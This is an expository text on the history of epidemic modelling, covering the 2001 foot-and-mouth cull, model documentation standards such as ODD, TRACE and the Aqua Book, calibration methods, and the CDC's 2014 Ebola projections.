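Nobody could observe how the 2001 epidemic would have gone without the contiguous cull, and comparing the periods before and after it does not help much, because the government introduced several other measures within days. Troops went to Devon on 19 March and to Cumbria on 21 March. The 3 km cull started and the Cabinet Office's crisis committee opened on 22 March, slaughter on suspicion began on 24 March, and the contiguous cull followed on 27 March. Attributing the later decline to any one of these measures requires ruling out the others.

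Comparing regions has the same problem. A critic named Sibley told The Western Producer that the disease died down in Cumbria, where the ministry had not applied the contiguous cull, and persisted in Devon, where it had. The Carlisle centre did cull fewer at-risk farms per infected farm than the other large centres. But Cumbria also had the 3 km sheep cull and far more infection, so the contiguous cull was not the only difference between the two counties.

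Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, ran simulations with the updated model from the 2001 starting conditions. They used the slaughter delays that actually occurred and varied only the treatment of neighbouring farms.

| Policy towards neighbouring farms | Farms losing animals (95% interval) | Average length in days |
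|---|---|---|
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 (9,499–16,188) | 346 |
| Cull some, lowest-risk farms first | 11,405 (9,105–13,186) | 234 |
| Cull some, at random | 10,413 (8,504–11,796) | 208 |
| Cull all | 9,223 (7,525–11,040) | 195 |
| Cull every farm within 0.8 km instead | 11,125 (8,620–13,845) | 137 |
| What happened | 10,598 | 220 |

In the model, the contiguous cull saves farms on average, even when officials choose the wrong neighbours, as they often did in 2001. Cattle farms and large farms were at highest risk, but the cull fell disproportionately on small sheep farms. Perhaps only a few per cent of the farms culled as a precaution were infected. Tildesley and colleagues estimate that poor targeting led to the loss of 1,000 to 2,000 extra farms. The 24/48-hour targets were rarely met, and meeting them would have saved about 2,000 farms.

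The intervals matter as much as the averages, because the real total of 10,598 farms lies inside the range for epidemics without a contiguous cull. The real epidemic was somewhat shorter than the 229 to 529 days the model gives without one, which is mild evidence for the cull, but only if the model is right. The benefit in the table depends on the kernel, the transmission rates and the rule for neighbours, all of which were fitted to or assumed for the same epidemic. At low transmission rates, the best strategy in the model is instead to cull only infected farms and dangerous contacts.

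Other re-analyses have the same problem. Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007), in *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*, assumed for simplicity that farms culled without a diagnosis had not been infectious, and wrote that key aspects of the epidemic "remain unexplained". That assumption matters to the dispute because one of the cull's two benefits is to remove undetected sources of infection. A later paper, *A Bayesian Ensemble Approach for Epidemiological Projections*, combined projections with and without the contiguous cull made under different modelling assumptions, and let the analyst state in advance how far to trust each. This quantifies the disagreement, but there are still no observations of how the epidemic would have gone without the cull.

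*All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* cites 2001 as a cautionary tale in which a model prompted the cull by forecasting a much larger outbreak than occurred. But an outbreak smaller than the projection for weaker controls is what one would expect to see if either the projection was too high or the cull worked.

The simulations scored policies by farms lost and days elapsed, not by economic cost. The National Audit Office put losses at between £4.5 billion and £5.4 billion for tourism and its suppliers, and £0.6 billion for farming and the food chain. Culling within 0.8 km would have lost about 1,900 more farms than culling all neighbours, but ended the epidemic about two months sooner. Which policy is better depends on how much a month of closed countryside costs, and Tildesley and colleagues left that to policymakers.

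### What the inquiries asked for

Iain Anderson concluded that the unpopular culls had contributed to disease control, but called the decision-making "haphazard and messy", especially over how to extend the culling. Nobody had debated the policy beforehand, so people argued about it during the outbreak. The Independent's *Cull of 6.5m animals 'may not have affected' spread of foot-and-mouth* reported that a European Parliament committee, in its draft conclusions, called it "controversial and doubtful" that the contiguous cull had curbed the epidemic.

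Anderson's one recommendation on scientific advice was that Defra, the new environment and farming department, keep a standing committee ready to advise in an emergency. He also asked for an up-to-date database of livestock and farming practices, definitions of key data agreed in advance, and legal provision for pre-emptive culling where well-informed veterinary and scientific advice justified it. These measures would give future modellers better data and a channel for their advice, but they do not include tests that a model should pass before a minister relies on it.

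Defra later set up a Science Advisory Council. The next outbreak came in August 2007, when the virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in Surrey. Anderson (2008), in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, found scientific advice far better integrated than in 2001. Vaccination teams were ready within five days, but ministers decided not to use them. Officials culled only animals on infected farms and dangerous contacts, and the outbreak ended at eight infected farms. The livestock data were still inaccurate and out of date, and Anderson asked again for an independent advisory committee.

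Surrey's sparse livestock probably helped limit the spread of the disease there. When Tildesley and colleagues simulated outbreaks starting in Surrey, an average of 30 farms lost their animals without a contiguous cull and 32 with one. For outbreaks starting in Cumbria, the averages were 9,207 and 6,018.

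## 2006 to 2015: protocols for documenting models

The first models of the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic were published only after the contiguous cull had begun. Earlier publication might not have helped outside readers much, because they often could not tell from the text of a simulation study what the program did. Between 2006 and 2015 ecologists, health economists and British civil servants each wrote rules to deal with this problem.

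### Why readers could not rebuild published models

Anyone with the three SIR equations, values for β and γ, and the initial number of infected people can reproduce the model's curve. An agent-based model has no such short description. It may consist of thousands of lines of code, and its results can depend on details that seem too minor to mention. Ecologists took up these models widely in the 1990s and social scientists around 2000, and each team described its program in its own way. As Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) recall in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, readers did not know where in a paper to look for a given piece of information. Many descriptions also left out details needed to recreate the program.

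Suppose a paper on school closure states that children become infectious two days before symptoms appear and stay at home once they have symptoms. On each simulated day, the program has to update everyone's health, set school attendance, and work out who meets whom. If it updates health first, an infected child spends two infectious days in class. If it sets attendance first, the child is already at school when symptoms appear and spends three. Both programs match the paper, but the second gives these children 50% more infectious time at school, so closing the schools will appear to prevent more infections.

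### The ODD protocol

The ecologist Volker Grimm and many co-authors proposed a remedy, the ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) protocol, in *A standard protocol for describing individual-based and agent-based models* (Grimm, Berger and colleagues, 2006). Modellers describe every model under the same seven headings in the same order, in ordinary prose with equations where needed, so that a reader can rebuild it in any programming language. Grimm and colleagues revised ODD in 2010 and 2020. The table uses the 2020 headings, with entries for an agent-based version of the imaginary city's school-closure model.

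| Element | What the modellers state | Entry for the city |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and patterns | The question, and the observations the model should reproduce | Does closing schools for six weeks lower the peak number of occupied beds over four months? Reported cases rise 5% a day, and transmission falls by a tenth in a school holiday |
| 2. Entities, state variables, and scales | What the model contains, what varies, and the units of time and space | Residents, households, classrooms and workplaces. Each resident has an age, a health state and a household. One-day steps for 120 days, with no map |
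| 3. Process overview and scheduling | What happens in each step, and in what order | Update health, keep children with symptoms at home, work out meetings, pass on infections, count occupied beds |
| 4. Design concepts | How the model handles 11 general ideas, such as chance and learning | Random numbers decide which meetings pass on infection. Residents do not learn |
| 5. Initialization | The state of everything at the start | One million residents with ages and households from the census, 100 of them infectious |
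| 6. Input data | Outside data that change conditions during a run | Holiday dates from the school calendar |
| 7. Submodels | Every equation and rule in full, with parameter values and their sources | Chance of infection after k meetings with infectious people: 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance per meeting |

**Purpose and patterns.** The official instructions, *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Grimm 2020), warn against purposes such as to "explore" or "investigate" a system, because a reader cannot judge whether a model has succeeded at exploring. The 2020 version of ODD added patterns to this element. Earlier versions had no place for the evidence modellers use to judge whether a model is fit for its purpose. Grimm and colleagues also want modellers to report patterns they thought essential beforehand but failed to reproduce, since a list of only successes could have been drawn up afterwards.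 If the team builds the model to reproduce the holiday in the city's entry, however, the holiday no longer counts as an independent test.

**Entities, state variables, and scales.** A state variable differs between entities or changes during the run, as a resident's health does. A parameter, such as p in the table, belongs with the submodels. Modellers can decide which variables to list by asking what they would have to save to stop a run and restart it from the same point.

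**Process overview and scheduling.** In the school model, this element would specify whether the infected child spends two or three infectious days in class. It must also state whether changes take effect at once or only after everyone has acted, which determines whether a child infected at breakfast can infect classmates the same morning.

**Design concepts.** This element records how the modellers thought about the model, though a reader could rebuild the model without it. The 11 concepts are basic principles, emergence, adaptation, objectives, learning, prediction, sensing, interaction, stochasticity, collectives and observation. The entry on emergence is probably the most useful to a health department, because it separates results that arise from the agents' behaviour from those a rule imposes. In the city's model, the fall in classroom infections emerges from the missed classroom meetings,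 but the team set the number of times children meet in parks, so part of the answer to the department's question is an assumption.

**Initialization and input data.** Modellers often confuse input data with parameters or with the starting state. Input data describe outside conditions that change as the simulation runs, such as the weather or holiday dates. If a model has no input data, its description should say so.

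**Submodels.** Grimm's guidance recommends rebuilding the important submodels in a spreadsheet from the written description alone, which tests both the description and the code. It also recommends running each submodel over every condition it could encounter. Suppose the chance of infection per meeting, p, is 3%, and a programmer adds up the chances. After three meetings with infectious people the program gives 9% instead of the correct 8.7%, an error that is easy to miss. After 40 meetings it gives 120%, when the correct figure is about 70%.

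In *The ODD protocol* (2010), Grimm, Berger and colleagues checked how people had used the protocol's first version. Of 54 publications that followed it, 38 were in ecology and two in epidemiology. Three-quarters used all seven elements correctly or went wrong on only one. The "Input" element caused the most trouble. Thirteen papers omitted it and seven listed parameters there, so the revision renamed it "Input data". More seriously, many papers still left the order of events unclear, which was one of the faults ODD was meant to correct. The reviewers made these judgements themselves, and they had helped to write the protocol.

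By 2020 the number of papers using ODD was still rising, but outside the life sciences its share of agent-based papers had changed little since 2011. One obstacle is length. A description typically takes 5 to 10 pages, and more than 30 for a complex model, so it often ends up in a supplement that reviewers read less carefully. Another problem is that modellers describe the model they have in mind. The 2020 update gives them the motto, "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". Grimm and colleagues now recommend a short summary in the main text and links from each part of the description to the matching code, like those provided for the honeybee model BEEHAVE.

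Epidemic modellers have been slow to adopt these protocols. Chaturvedi and colleagues took a random sample of 100 recent infectious-disease modelling studies and found that only one reported using a guideline, which was a general guideline for agent-based models. Other reviews found low levels of documentation among agent-based COVID-19 models.

### TRACE: recording the tests

An ODD description covers the model but leaves out most of what the team did with it. Grimm and colleagues compare it to the "materials" half of a paper's materials and methods section. A reader could rebuild the city's model from its ODD description without learning whether anyone had compared the model's results with hospital records.

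Schmolke, Thorbek and colleagues (2010), in *Ecological models supporting environmental decision making*, proposed a second document, TRACE (originally "transparent and comprehensive ecological modelling"), to cover the whole modelling process. They argued that good practice was already well known but that modellers ignored it, perhaps because they had little incentive to follow it and decision-makers were not involved. Grimm, Augusiak and colleagues (2014), in *Towards better modelling and decision support*, redefined TRACE as a tool for planning and carrying out the work as well as documenting it, because they thought the word "documentation" did not convey its urgency.

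A TRACE document has eight parts. The first two state the problem and describe the model, usually in ODD form. The third assesses the data and the fourth the simplifying assumptions. The remaining four cover testing:

- **Implementation verification** shows how the team checked the code. For the city, this part would include the hand calculation that gives 105 infectious people after one day.
- **Model output verification** shows how well the output fits the data and how much of the fit comes from calibration. The team would report that it had adjusted transmission until cases rose by 5% a day, so the match with that figure is no evidence for the model.
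- **Model analysis** contains the sensitivity runs, such as those with infectious periods from five to ten days.
- **Model output corroboration** compares the model with data that played no part in building or fitting it. If the team had kept the school holiday out of its design, the failed prediction of a drop of a quarter would appear here.

The distinction between the second and fourth of these parts addresses a complaint Oreskes and colleagues made in 1994, that modellers called a model "verified" after adjusting it to the same data they were testing it against. But the modellers write the TRACE document themselves, and the format doesn't require any particular test. TRACE works best if they start the document early, because a team that waits until the paper is finished has to reconstruct from memory why it rejected an earlier version of the model. *Keeping modelling notebooks with TRACE*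 recommends a running notebook, like the ones laboratory scientists use, from which the team can later compile the document.

### Two descriptions for two kinds of reader

Health economists use models to estimate what a treatment will cost and how much it will improve health, often decades ahead. Health services rely on the results to decide what to pay for, and the companies that sell the treatments commission many of the models. In 2012 the joint task force of ISPOR and SMDM published seven reports on good practice, one of them about models of disease transmission. The report by Eddy and colleagues, which sets out five types of validation, also covers transparency.

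"Model Transparency and Validation" (2012) separates a nontechnical description for everyone from technical documentation for experts, which modellers can choose to share only under agreements that protect their intellectual property. The nontechnical description covers the type of model and its intended uses, funding, structure, inputs, outputs, data sources, validation methods and results, and limitations.

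A parent or councillor could use the city's nontechnical description, perhaps four pages long, to question the contact assumptions. Only the technical documentation would show a coding error that counts every school contact twice. If a company owned the model and kept that documentation private, the department would have to rely on the experts who had signed the confidentiality agreement to find such errors. ODD does not separate technical from nontechnical documentation. The ODD paper acknowledges that teams who have spent years on a program want to benefit from it before others do, and suggests publishing at least the key algorithms.

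Most of the guidance has continued to come from health economics, which produced 33 of the 53 documents that Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed. Eleven of the documents covered infectious-disease models, but each applied only to certain pathogens or uses. Checklists for epidemic models in general appeared only after 2020.

### The railway franchise and the Aqua Book

The British government wrote its rules for checking models after a rail competition failed. In October 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled the competition to run the InterCity West Coast line, after naming FirstGroup the winner. Officials had made mistakes with inflation and passenger numbers when calculating how much money bidders had to guarantee. Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior civil servant, then reviewed how departments checked their models and reported in 2013. A working group set up after the review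 wrote *The Aqua Book* (2015), whose name comes from "analytical quality assurance".

The 2015 edition named three roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis and explains the context, an analyst does the work, and an assurer checks it. The revised edition now in force, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), adds an approver, who examines the work of the analyst and the assurer before sign-off. In the city, the commissioner might be the head of the health department, the analyst the modelling team, the assurer a modeller from another team and the approver the department's chief analyst. In a small project one person may hold several roles, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

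Checks should be in proportion to how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. A rough estimate for an internal meeting may need only the analyst's own tests and a colleague's review. A complicated new model that will be used to decide whether a million people's schools close needs review by outside experts, and possibly an external audit. If the risk is still high after the planned checks, the department has to add more, abandon the analysis or transfer the risk. If the analysis goes ahead, whoever commissioned it should fully understand what could go wrong. Analysts should also check an old model again before reusing it for a new question.

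Several of the recommended records resemble parts of TRACE. The assumptions log lists each assumption with its effect on the result, its reliability, the reason for it, who made it and who signed it off. An assurance statement summarises the checks and the known limitations. The revised edition also suggests a "sunset date" after which nobody should use the analysis without reviewing it, and adds guidance on artificial intelligence and other models whose workings users cannot inspect. Departments should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, though they may leave some out, for example for national security reasons or because the policy is still being developed. When a university or company builds the model, the department that commissioned it is still accountable for meeting the requirements.

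Only some of this is compulsory. In the revised book, "shall" marks a requirement, such as independent assurance, and "should" means that a department must comply or explain why it did not, as with the annual list of models. The UK government's *Government functional standard GovS 010*, updated in August 2025, uses the same two words and refers departments to the book for detailed guidance.

Two features limit how far these rules would help in an epidemic. First, when work is urgent, the rules accept that the need for an answer may outweigh the risk of poor quality, and analysts then follow separate guidance. Ministers in March 2001 would have claimed that exception. Second, the book defines validation as checking that the analysis meets its users' needs. It also mentions testing the concepts behind a model and its behaviour in operation, but a department could still be satisfied with a model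 that nobody had compared with events.

Formal rules do not catch every ordinary error. The Department for Education, which designed a tool for government bodies to rate their own quality assurance, miscalculated schools' funding allocations for 2024–25, and its checks missed the mistake. The department published an independent review of what had gone wrong, and the reviewers praised its openness. Other departments can learn from the case.

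### What a good description leaves untested

Suppose the city's team does everything these documents recommend. It states in the ODD description that children make no extra contacts while schools are closed, and repeats this in the nontechnical summary and the assumptions log, with the name of the official who approved it. Another team rebuilds the model from the description and gets identical results. This shows that both teams built the same model, but the assumption could still be false.

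With an infectious period of five days, the epidemic shrinks if school closure removes a quarter of transmission, as the model assumes. If children still meet in parks and at one another's houses, so that closure removes only a tenth, the reproduction number stays at about 1.13 and cases keep rising. The result depends on this assumption, but documenting it carefully would not show that it is wrong.

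Thorough documentation can do harm if decision-makers treat it as evidence of accuracy. *[In]Credible Models* distinguishes the model builder's risk, that users reject a sound model, from the model user's risk, that they trust an unsound one. Good records of the tests reduce both risks, but a long description without tests may reduce the builder's risk and increase the user's. *[In]Credible Models* also cites a review of agent-based models that governments had used since 2000. None of the publications in the review mentioned a formal quality check by the public body before use, though some bodies may have made checks that nobody wrote up.

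The assumptions log comes closest to dealing with the problem, because it requires an estimate of how reliable each assumption is and how much it affects the result. The city's entry on children's contacts would show a large effect and weak evidence. Before deciding whether to close the schools, the department could then ask parents what their children did during the last holiday, or compare case counts from before and after that holiday.

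## 2014 to 2018: calibration and the Ebola epidemic

Modellers can measure some model parameters directly but must infer others through calibration, and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed how much can depend on this step. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* gives the final toll as 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths. Chretien and colleagues, in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, found 66 modelling studies from about 18 months of the response. Most of the forecasts predicted many more cases than occurred.

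### How modellers fit a model

A team first decides which parameters to fit and which to fix at values from elsewhere. In 2014 modellers could take Ebola's incubation period from earlier outbreaks, but they had to fit the transmission rate, because it depends on how local families nurse the sick and bury the dead. Dankwa, Cavalli and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of transmission-dynamic infectious disease models*, warn that fitted values can change with the choice of what to fix. For example, if the fixed incubation period is wrong, the fitted transmission rate will be wrong too, because fitting adjusts it to compensate for the error.

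The team then chooses target data for the model to match, such as weekly cases, deaths or occupied beds, and a measure of how closely it matches them. The simplest measure is least squares. The team subtracts each week's reported count from the model's count, squares the difference, adds up the squares, and prefers the parameter values with the smallest total. Suppose a district reports 10, 20 and 40 cases in three weeks, and two sets of parameter values produce curves A and B.

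| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 10 | 20 | 40 | |
| Curve A | 10 | 22 | 50 | 0 + 4 + 100 = 104 |
| Curve B | 18 | 26 | 38 | 64 + 36 + 4 = 104 |

The curves fit equally well by least squares, which counts a difference of 10 cases the same whether the model predicted 18 or 50. But a count that should average 50 often comes out 10 too low by chance, while a count that should average 18 seldom comes out 8 too low. Maximum likelihood accounts for this. The team specifies how reports scatter around the model's curve, calculates how probable the actual reports would be under each set of parameter values, and chooses the set that makes them most probable. If the reports scatter as random counts do (a Poisson distribution), they are almost six times as probable under curve A as under curve B.

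Next the team searches for parameter values that fit the data. It can try every combination on a grid, or start with one set of values and keep adjusting it until no small change improves the fit. Both are optimisation methods, which *Calibration of individual-based models to epidemiological data* (Hazelbag, Dushoff and colleagues, 2020) contrasts with sampling methods. Optimisation gives a single best set of values, and the team needs a further calculation to get a margin of error. With sampling, the team gets many sets that fit the data reasonably well, so it can simulate the policy with each one and see whether the answer changes.

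Markov chain Monte Carlo is a method for sampling possible parameter values step by step. At each step the program proposes a small random change to the current values. If the new values fit the data better, it moves to them. If they fit worse, it still sometimes moves, but less often the worse the fit. In the example, it would accept a move from A to B about one time in six, provided the team had thought both equally plausible beforehand. After many thousands of steps, the time the program has spent near each set of values shows how probable that set is, given the data and the team's prior beliefs.

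This method needs a likelihood, which is often impractical to calculate for an agent-based model. The probability of seeing exactly 10, 20 and 40 cases is a sum over every possible history of who infected whom, and even a small town has far too many histories to add up. Approximate Bayesian computation uses simulation instead. The team draws parameter values at random from plausible ranges, runs the model with each draw, and keeps the values that produce case counts close enough to the reported ones. If 400 of 100,000 draws are kept, those 400 together form the estimate.

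Modellers have to judge what counts as "close enough", because a loose tolerance accepts poor parameter values and a strict one accepts few. The method is also slow, since 100,000 one-minute runs take one processor 69 days. Some teams save time by assuming a convenient distribution for the model's output and calculating what Hazelbag and colleagues call a "surrogate" likelihood. Dankwa and colleagues found that modellers used approximate Bayesian computation more often with agent-based models and Markov chain Monte Carlo more often with compartmental ones.

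### Two epidemics with the same early cases

A better search cannot solve the identifiability problem that the imaginary city had, where two infectious periods fitted the same cases. Suppose cases of a new disease double every five days. The early growth rate r (β − γ) and the infectious period D (1/γ) together determine R0:

```
growth rate r = ln 2 / 5 = 0.139 per day
R0 = β/γ = 1 + r × D
```

Early case counts are enough to estimate the growth rate r but not the infectious period D. The table compares an infectious period of five days with one of ten, and then shows what would happen if the government cut contacts by 45%.

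| | Infectious for 5 days | Infectious for 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Early doubling time | 5 days | 5 days |
| R0 | 1.69 | 2.39 |
| Reproduction number after the cut | 0.93 | 1.31 |
| What cases then do | Halve about every 50 days | Double about every 22 days |
| Smallest cut that stops growth | 41% | 58% |

Both versions fit the early data equally well, no matter how many weeks of data the team collects during exponential growth. Their fits begin to differ only when a noticeable share of the population has been infected, which is too late to inform the decision.

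The calibration method determines whether anyone notices this ambiguity. Markov chain Monte Carlo with both parameters free would return many pairs, with R0 rising as the infectious period rises, and in some of those pairs the epidemic would grow after the cut. An optimiser would return one pair, which might depend only on where the search began. If the team fixed D at five days, the interval around R0 could be very narrow and still exclude the true value. Fitting more parameters makes such ambiguity more likely, and in 17 of the 55 studies where Hazelbag and colleagues could count both, there appeared to be more fitted parameters than target statistics.

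Contact tracing can show how long people remain infectious. The policy's effect can also show this, because three weeks after the cut, cases would have fallen by a quarter in one version and nearly doubled in the other. A government that can't wait for either kind of evidence could plan for the larger cut.

Estimates of Ebola's basic reproduction number, R0, differed between studies. Althaus (2014), in *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV)*, fitted a model to reported cases and deaths by maximum likelihood and estimated R0 in Sierra Leone at 2.53, with a 95% interval of 2.41 to 2.67. *Understanding Ebola* lists two other estimates for the country, 2.02 and 1.4, both well below that interval. The estimate of 1.4 came from a model in which people mix in clusters. Chretien and colleagues suggest that identifiability may explain part of the variation between estimates, even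 among studies that used the same data at about the same time.

### The 1.4 million projection

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up a modelling task force in August 2014. Its best-known work is *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, which CDC published on 26 September. The model, EbolaResponse, was a spreadsheet. It added an incubation stage to the basic epidemic model and assumed that patients were infectious for six days, including the time before a traditional burial, where mourners may touch the body. It divided patients into three groups.

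| Where patients are | People each infects per day | Over six days | Share of patients, August 2014 | Share in a control scenario, December 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or Ebola treatment unit | 0.02 | 0.12 | 10% | 25% |
| Home or community, with precautions and safe burial | 0.03 | 0.18 | 8% | 45% |
| Home, with no effective isolation | 0.3 | 1.8 | 82% | 30% |
| Average over all patients | | | 1.50 | 0.65 |

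The bottom row shows why the team told governments to aim for 70% of patients in the two safer groups. On these numbers, the average patient in August infected 1.5 people. At 70%, that average would fall to 0.65, well below 1, the level under which the epidemic shrinks.

The team calibrated the model by adjusting the shares in each group, the daily risks and the number of cases arriving from elsewhere until the model's running total matched the reported one, judging the match by eye. The model gave 1,552 cases for Liberia by late August against 1,550 reported, and 1,112 for Sierra Leone against 1,117. But the team could adjust so many things, including the 80 imported cases it added to Liberia's epidemic over about ten weeks, that a close match was almost guaranteed.

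The total also could not show how much isolation helps. Suppose each patient in the safer groups infected 0.9 people and each of the others infected 1.63. The August average would still be 1.5, and the model would fit the reports just as well. With 70% of patients in the safer groups, however, the average would be 1.12 and the epidemic would keep growing. A value of 0.9 is plausible, since the report's table of earlier outbreaks gives estimates for hospital patients of 0.4 and 0.01, with intervals reaching above 2.

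Many patients never appeared in the official counts. To estimate how many, Meltzer and colleagues compared the model's figure of 143 beds in use in Liberia on 28 August with the 320 that experts believed were in use. The ratio is about 2.2, and the team chose a correction factor of 2.5.

It then extended the trend to project that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after the correction. The last data came from late August, so the projection covered 145 days. Cases doubling about every 20 days would double a little over seven times in that period, increasing by a factor of about 150. With a doubling time of 25 days, the factor would have been about 56. The team had tested the model on roughly two weeks of new reports and found its estimates 9% too high for Liberia and slightly too low for Sierra Leone. A test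 that short cannot distinguish much between doubling times. The report suggested that limiting such projections to about three months might be better.

The figure was meant to show how delay would worsen the epidemic. In a second scenario, Liberia moved 70% of patients into treatment units over three months. If this began on 23 September, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day. If it began a month later, they would peak at 4,178 a day, and after another month's delay they would reach 10,184 a day by 20 January without having peaked. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" once the measures already promised took effect.

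### What happened, and the authors' defence

By mid-January 2015 the three worst-affected countries had reported about 21,000 cases. The projection of 550,000 reported cases was about 26 times too high, even though the 21,000 includes Guinea, which the projection left out. According to a Press Herald profile of Martin Meltzer, the estimate that included unreported cases was 65 times worse than what happened, but that comparison is less fair because the 21,000 counts only reported cases.

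Meltzer defended the number as never meant to predict what would happen. The team assumed no further interventions and no change in behaviour, and Meltzer told Popular Science, in *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted*, that "we very much hoped that we would be wrong". CDC's *Questions and Answers* called the estimates "a warning and a call to action" and said the agency could not guarantee their accuracy. In *Ebola*, a letter to *Nature*, Rivers (2014) argued that critics who said the models had failed misrepresented the models' aims, and that case counts below the modelled baseline were an early sign that the response was working.

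The logic is sound, because the scenario's conditions did not hold, but the epidemic still offers some evidence about the projection. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares projected and reported cases up to 27 December 2014. In Liberia the model had projected about 226,000 cases and officials reported 8,012. In Sierra Leone it had projected about 7,600 and officials reported 9,409. Sierra Leone therefore reported more cases with extra help than the model had projected without it. Better reporting may account for the excess, since CDC had lowered its correction factor for underreporting there from 2.5 to 2.0. But it would not explain why the epidemic with help was about as large as the one projected without it.

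Weekly cases in Liberia peaked in mid-September, before CDC published the projection, so the projection cannot have caused the decline. Possible causes include aid already on its way and changes in how families cared for the sick and buried the dead. The response that followed the projection may well have speeded the decline. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated that treatment units alone prevented 2,244 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. They calculated this with EbolaResponse, so the result depends on the same assumptions about how much isolation helps. Researchers had the same difficulty with the 2001 cull, because the models that supported the policy also supplied most of the evidence that it had worked.

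Readers had some reason to take the number as a forecast. Meltzer used the word himself in Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*, saying "Our forecasts are based on the idea that nothing will change". The report gave no probability that nothing would change, and no central estimate of what the team expected. Its range from 550,000 to 1.4 million reflected only doubt about unreported cases. On the day the report came out, Peter Piot, a co-discoverer of the virus, called the figure "not a useful estimate" in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert reaction to Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimate* (2014), because no one should assume that collective efforts would have no effect.

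The projection's usefulness depends on what it was used for. A rough figure would be enough to persuade governments to act quickly, provided the direction was right. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues credit the projection, among other factors, with leading CDC and US officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid. Keiji Fukuda of the World Health Organization (WHO), a former CDC colleague, told the Press Herald that he thought it had "galvanized countries". Most of this testimony comes from people close to the CDC, and the United Nations was making the same case in an appeal at the time. The projection would have been badly misleading for deciding how many beds to build for January. A warning that turns out far too high may also weaken the next one, a risk that Aaron King, a modeller at the University of Michigan, stressed in the Press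 Herald profile.

Shorter projections did better. WHO projected just over 20,000 cases by early November, and about 13,000 were reported. Bryan Lewis of Virginia Tech, whose first estimates were several hundred thousand cases in Liberia, told Scientific American that his team had turned to short-term projections, which came closer to the reported numbers. Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, issued new six-week forecasts every week. By the end of October they reported some evidence of slowing growth in Liberia. Frequent updating lets modellers adjust for changes in behaviour they did not foresee, but they cannot use it to predict what would happen under a policy nobody has tried.

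### Why running totals hide uncertainty

King had already published a more technical criticism of how many Ebola modellers fitted their models. They fitted a deterministic model, which always gives the same curve for the same parameter values, to cumulative case counts. CDC's team had also fitted cumulative counts. *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues, 2015) tested the practice on epidemics for which the right answer was known.

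They used a model with random variation to generate 500 artificial outbreaks, each 39 weeks long, at each of three levels of reporting noise. They fitted the deterministic version of the model to each outbreak twice, once to the weekly counts and once to the cumulative counts. Each fit gave an estimate of R0 and a 99% confidence interval, which should contain the true value 99% of the time. The intervals from the cumulative counts contained it only about 25% of the time.

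The estimates of R0 were about right on average with either kind of data, but fitting to running totals gave too small a margin of error. If a clinic reports 30 cases too many in week three, only one weekly count is wrong, but the running total is 30 too high from then on. Least squares and similar methods treat each total as independent evidence, so they count the same mistake again every week. Running totals also look smooth, because they can only rise and each new week is a small part of the whole. This smoothness makes the reports appear more accurate than they are, so the fitting procedure greatly underestimates the noise.

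Forecasting with a deterministic model adds a further error. In a real outbreak, early chance events, such as one infected traveller reaching a city, can change the course of the epidemic, so uncertainty should grow with the length of the forecast. A deterministic model leaves out chance, so its margins of error widen far too slowly.

King and colleagues then fitted a model with random variation to the weekly reports from West Africa that were available at the start of October 2014. For Sierra Leone, it gave a much wider range of future cases than the deterministic model did. When they simulated epidemics from the fitted model, cases varied more from week to week than the reported cases had in Guinea, Liberia or the region as a whole, so something in the model was wrong for those places. They suspected the assumption that everyone mixes evenly, because maps showed the disease flaring up in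 scattered local hotspots. With a deterministic model, they would have attributed all such discrepancies to reporting errors.

King and colleagues recommended fitting models to raw counts and never to running totals, checking the effect of any assumption the data violate, avoiding deterministic models for forecasts, and generally preferring models that include chance. This advice would have made the uncertainty around CDC's central figure visible, but it would not have corrected the figure, since fitting to running totals did not bias R0 in the simulations. It also does not address the problem in the table of two epidemics. King and colleagues said they had sidestepped the identifiability of quantities such as the infectious period, so even their wider intervals leave out part of the uncertainty.

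### Testing models on outbreaks with a known answer

In the spring of 2015, modellers who had worked on the epidemic met at the US National Institutes of Health to review their work. They found it hard to say whose model had done best. Teams had made predictions at different times, from different data and for different areas, and nobody could observe how the epidemic would have gone without interventions. So they decided to hold a contest on artificial outbreaks. The Research and Policy for Infectious Disease Dynamics (RAPIDD) programme ran the contest, and *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports the results.

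The organisers generated four outbreaks with an agent-based model of Liberia that simulated individual households, treatment units and burial teams. They then degraded the data to try to imitate how officials had collected, reported and communicated information in 2014 (Ajelli, Zhang and colleagues, 2018, *The RAPIDD Ebola forecasting challenge*). In scenario 1, teams received detailed patient records with little noise. In scenario 4, they received poor data and vague information about control measures, and the measures failed to stop the epidemic.

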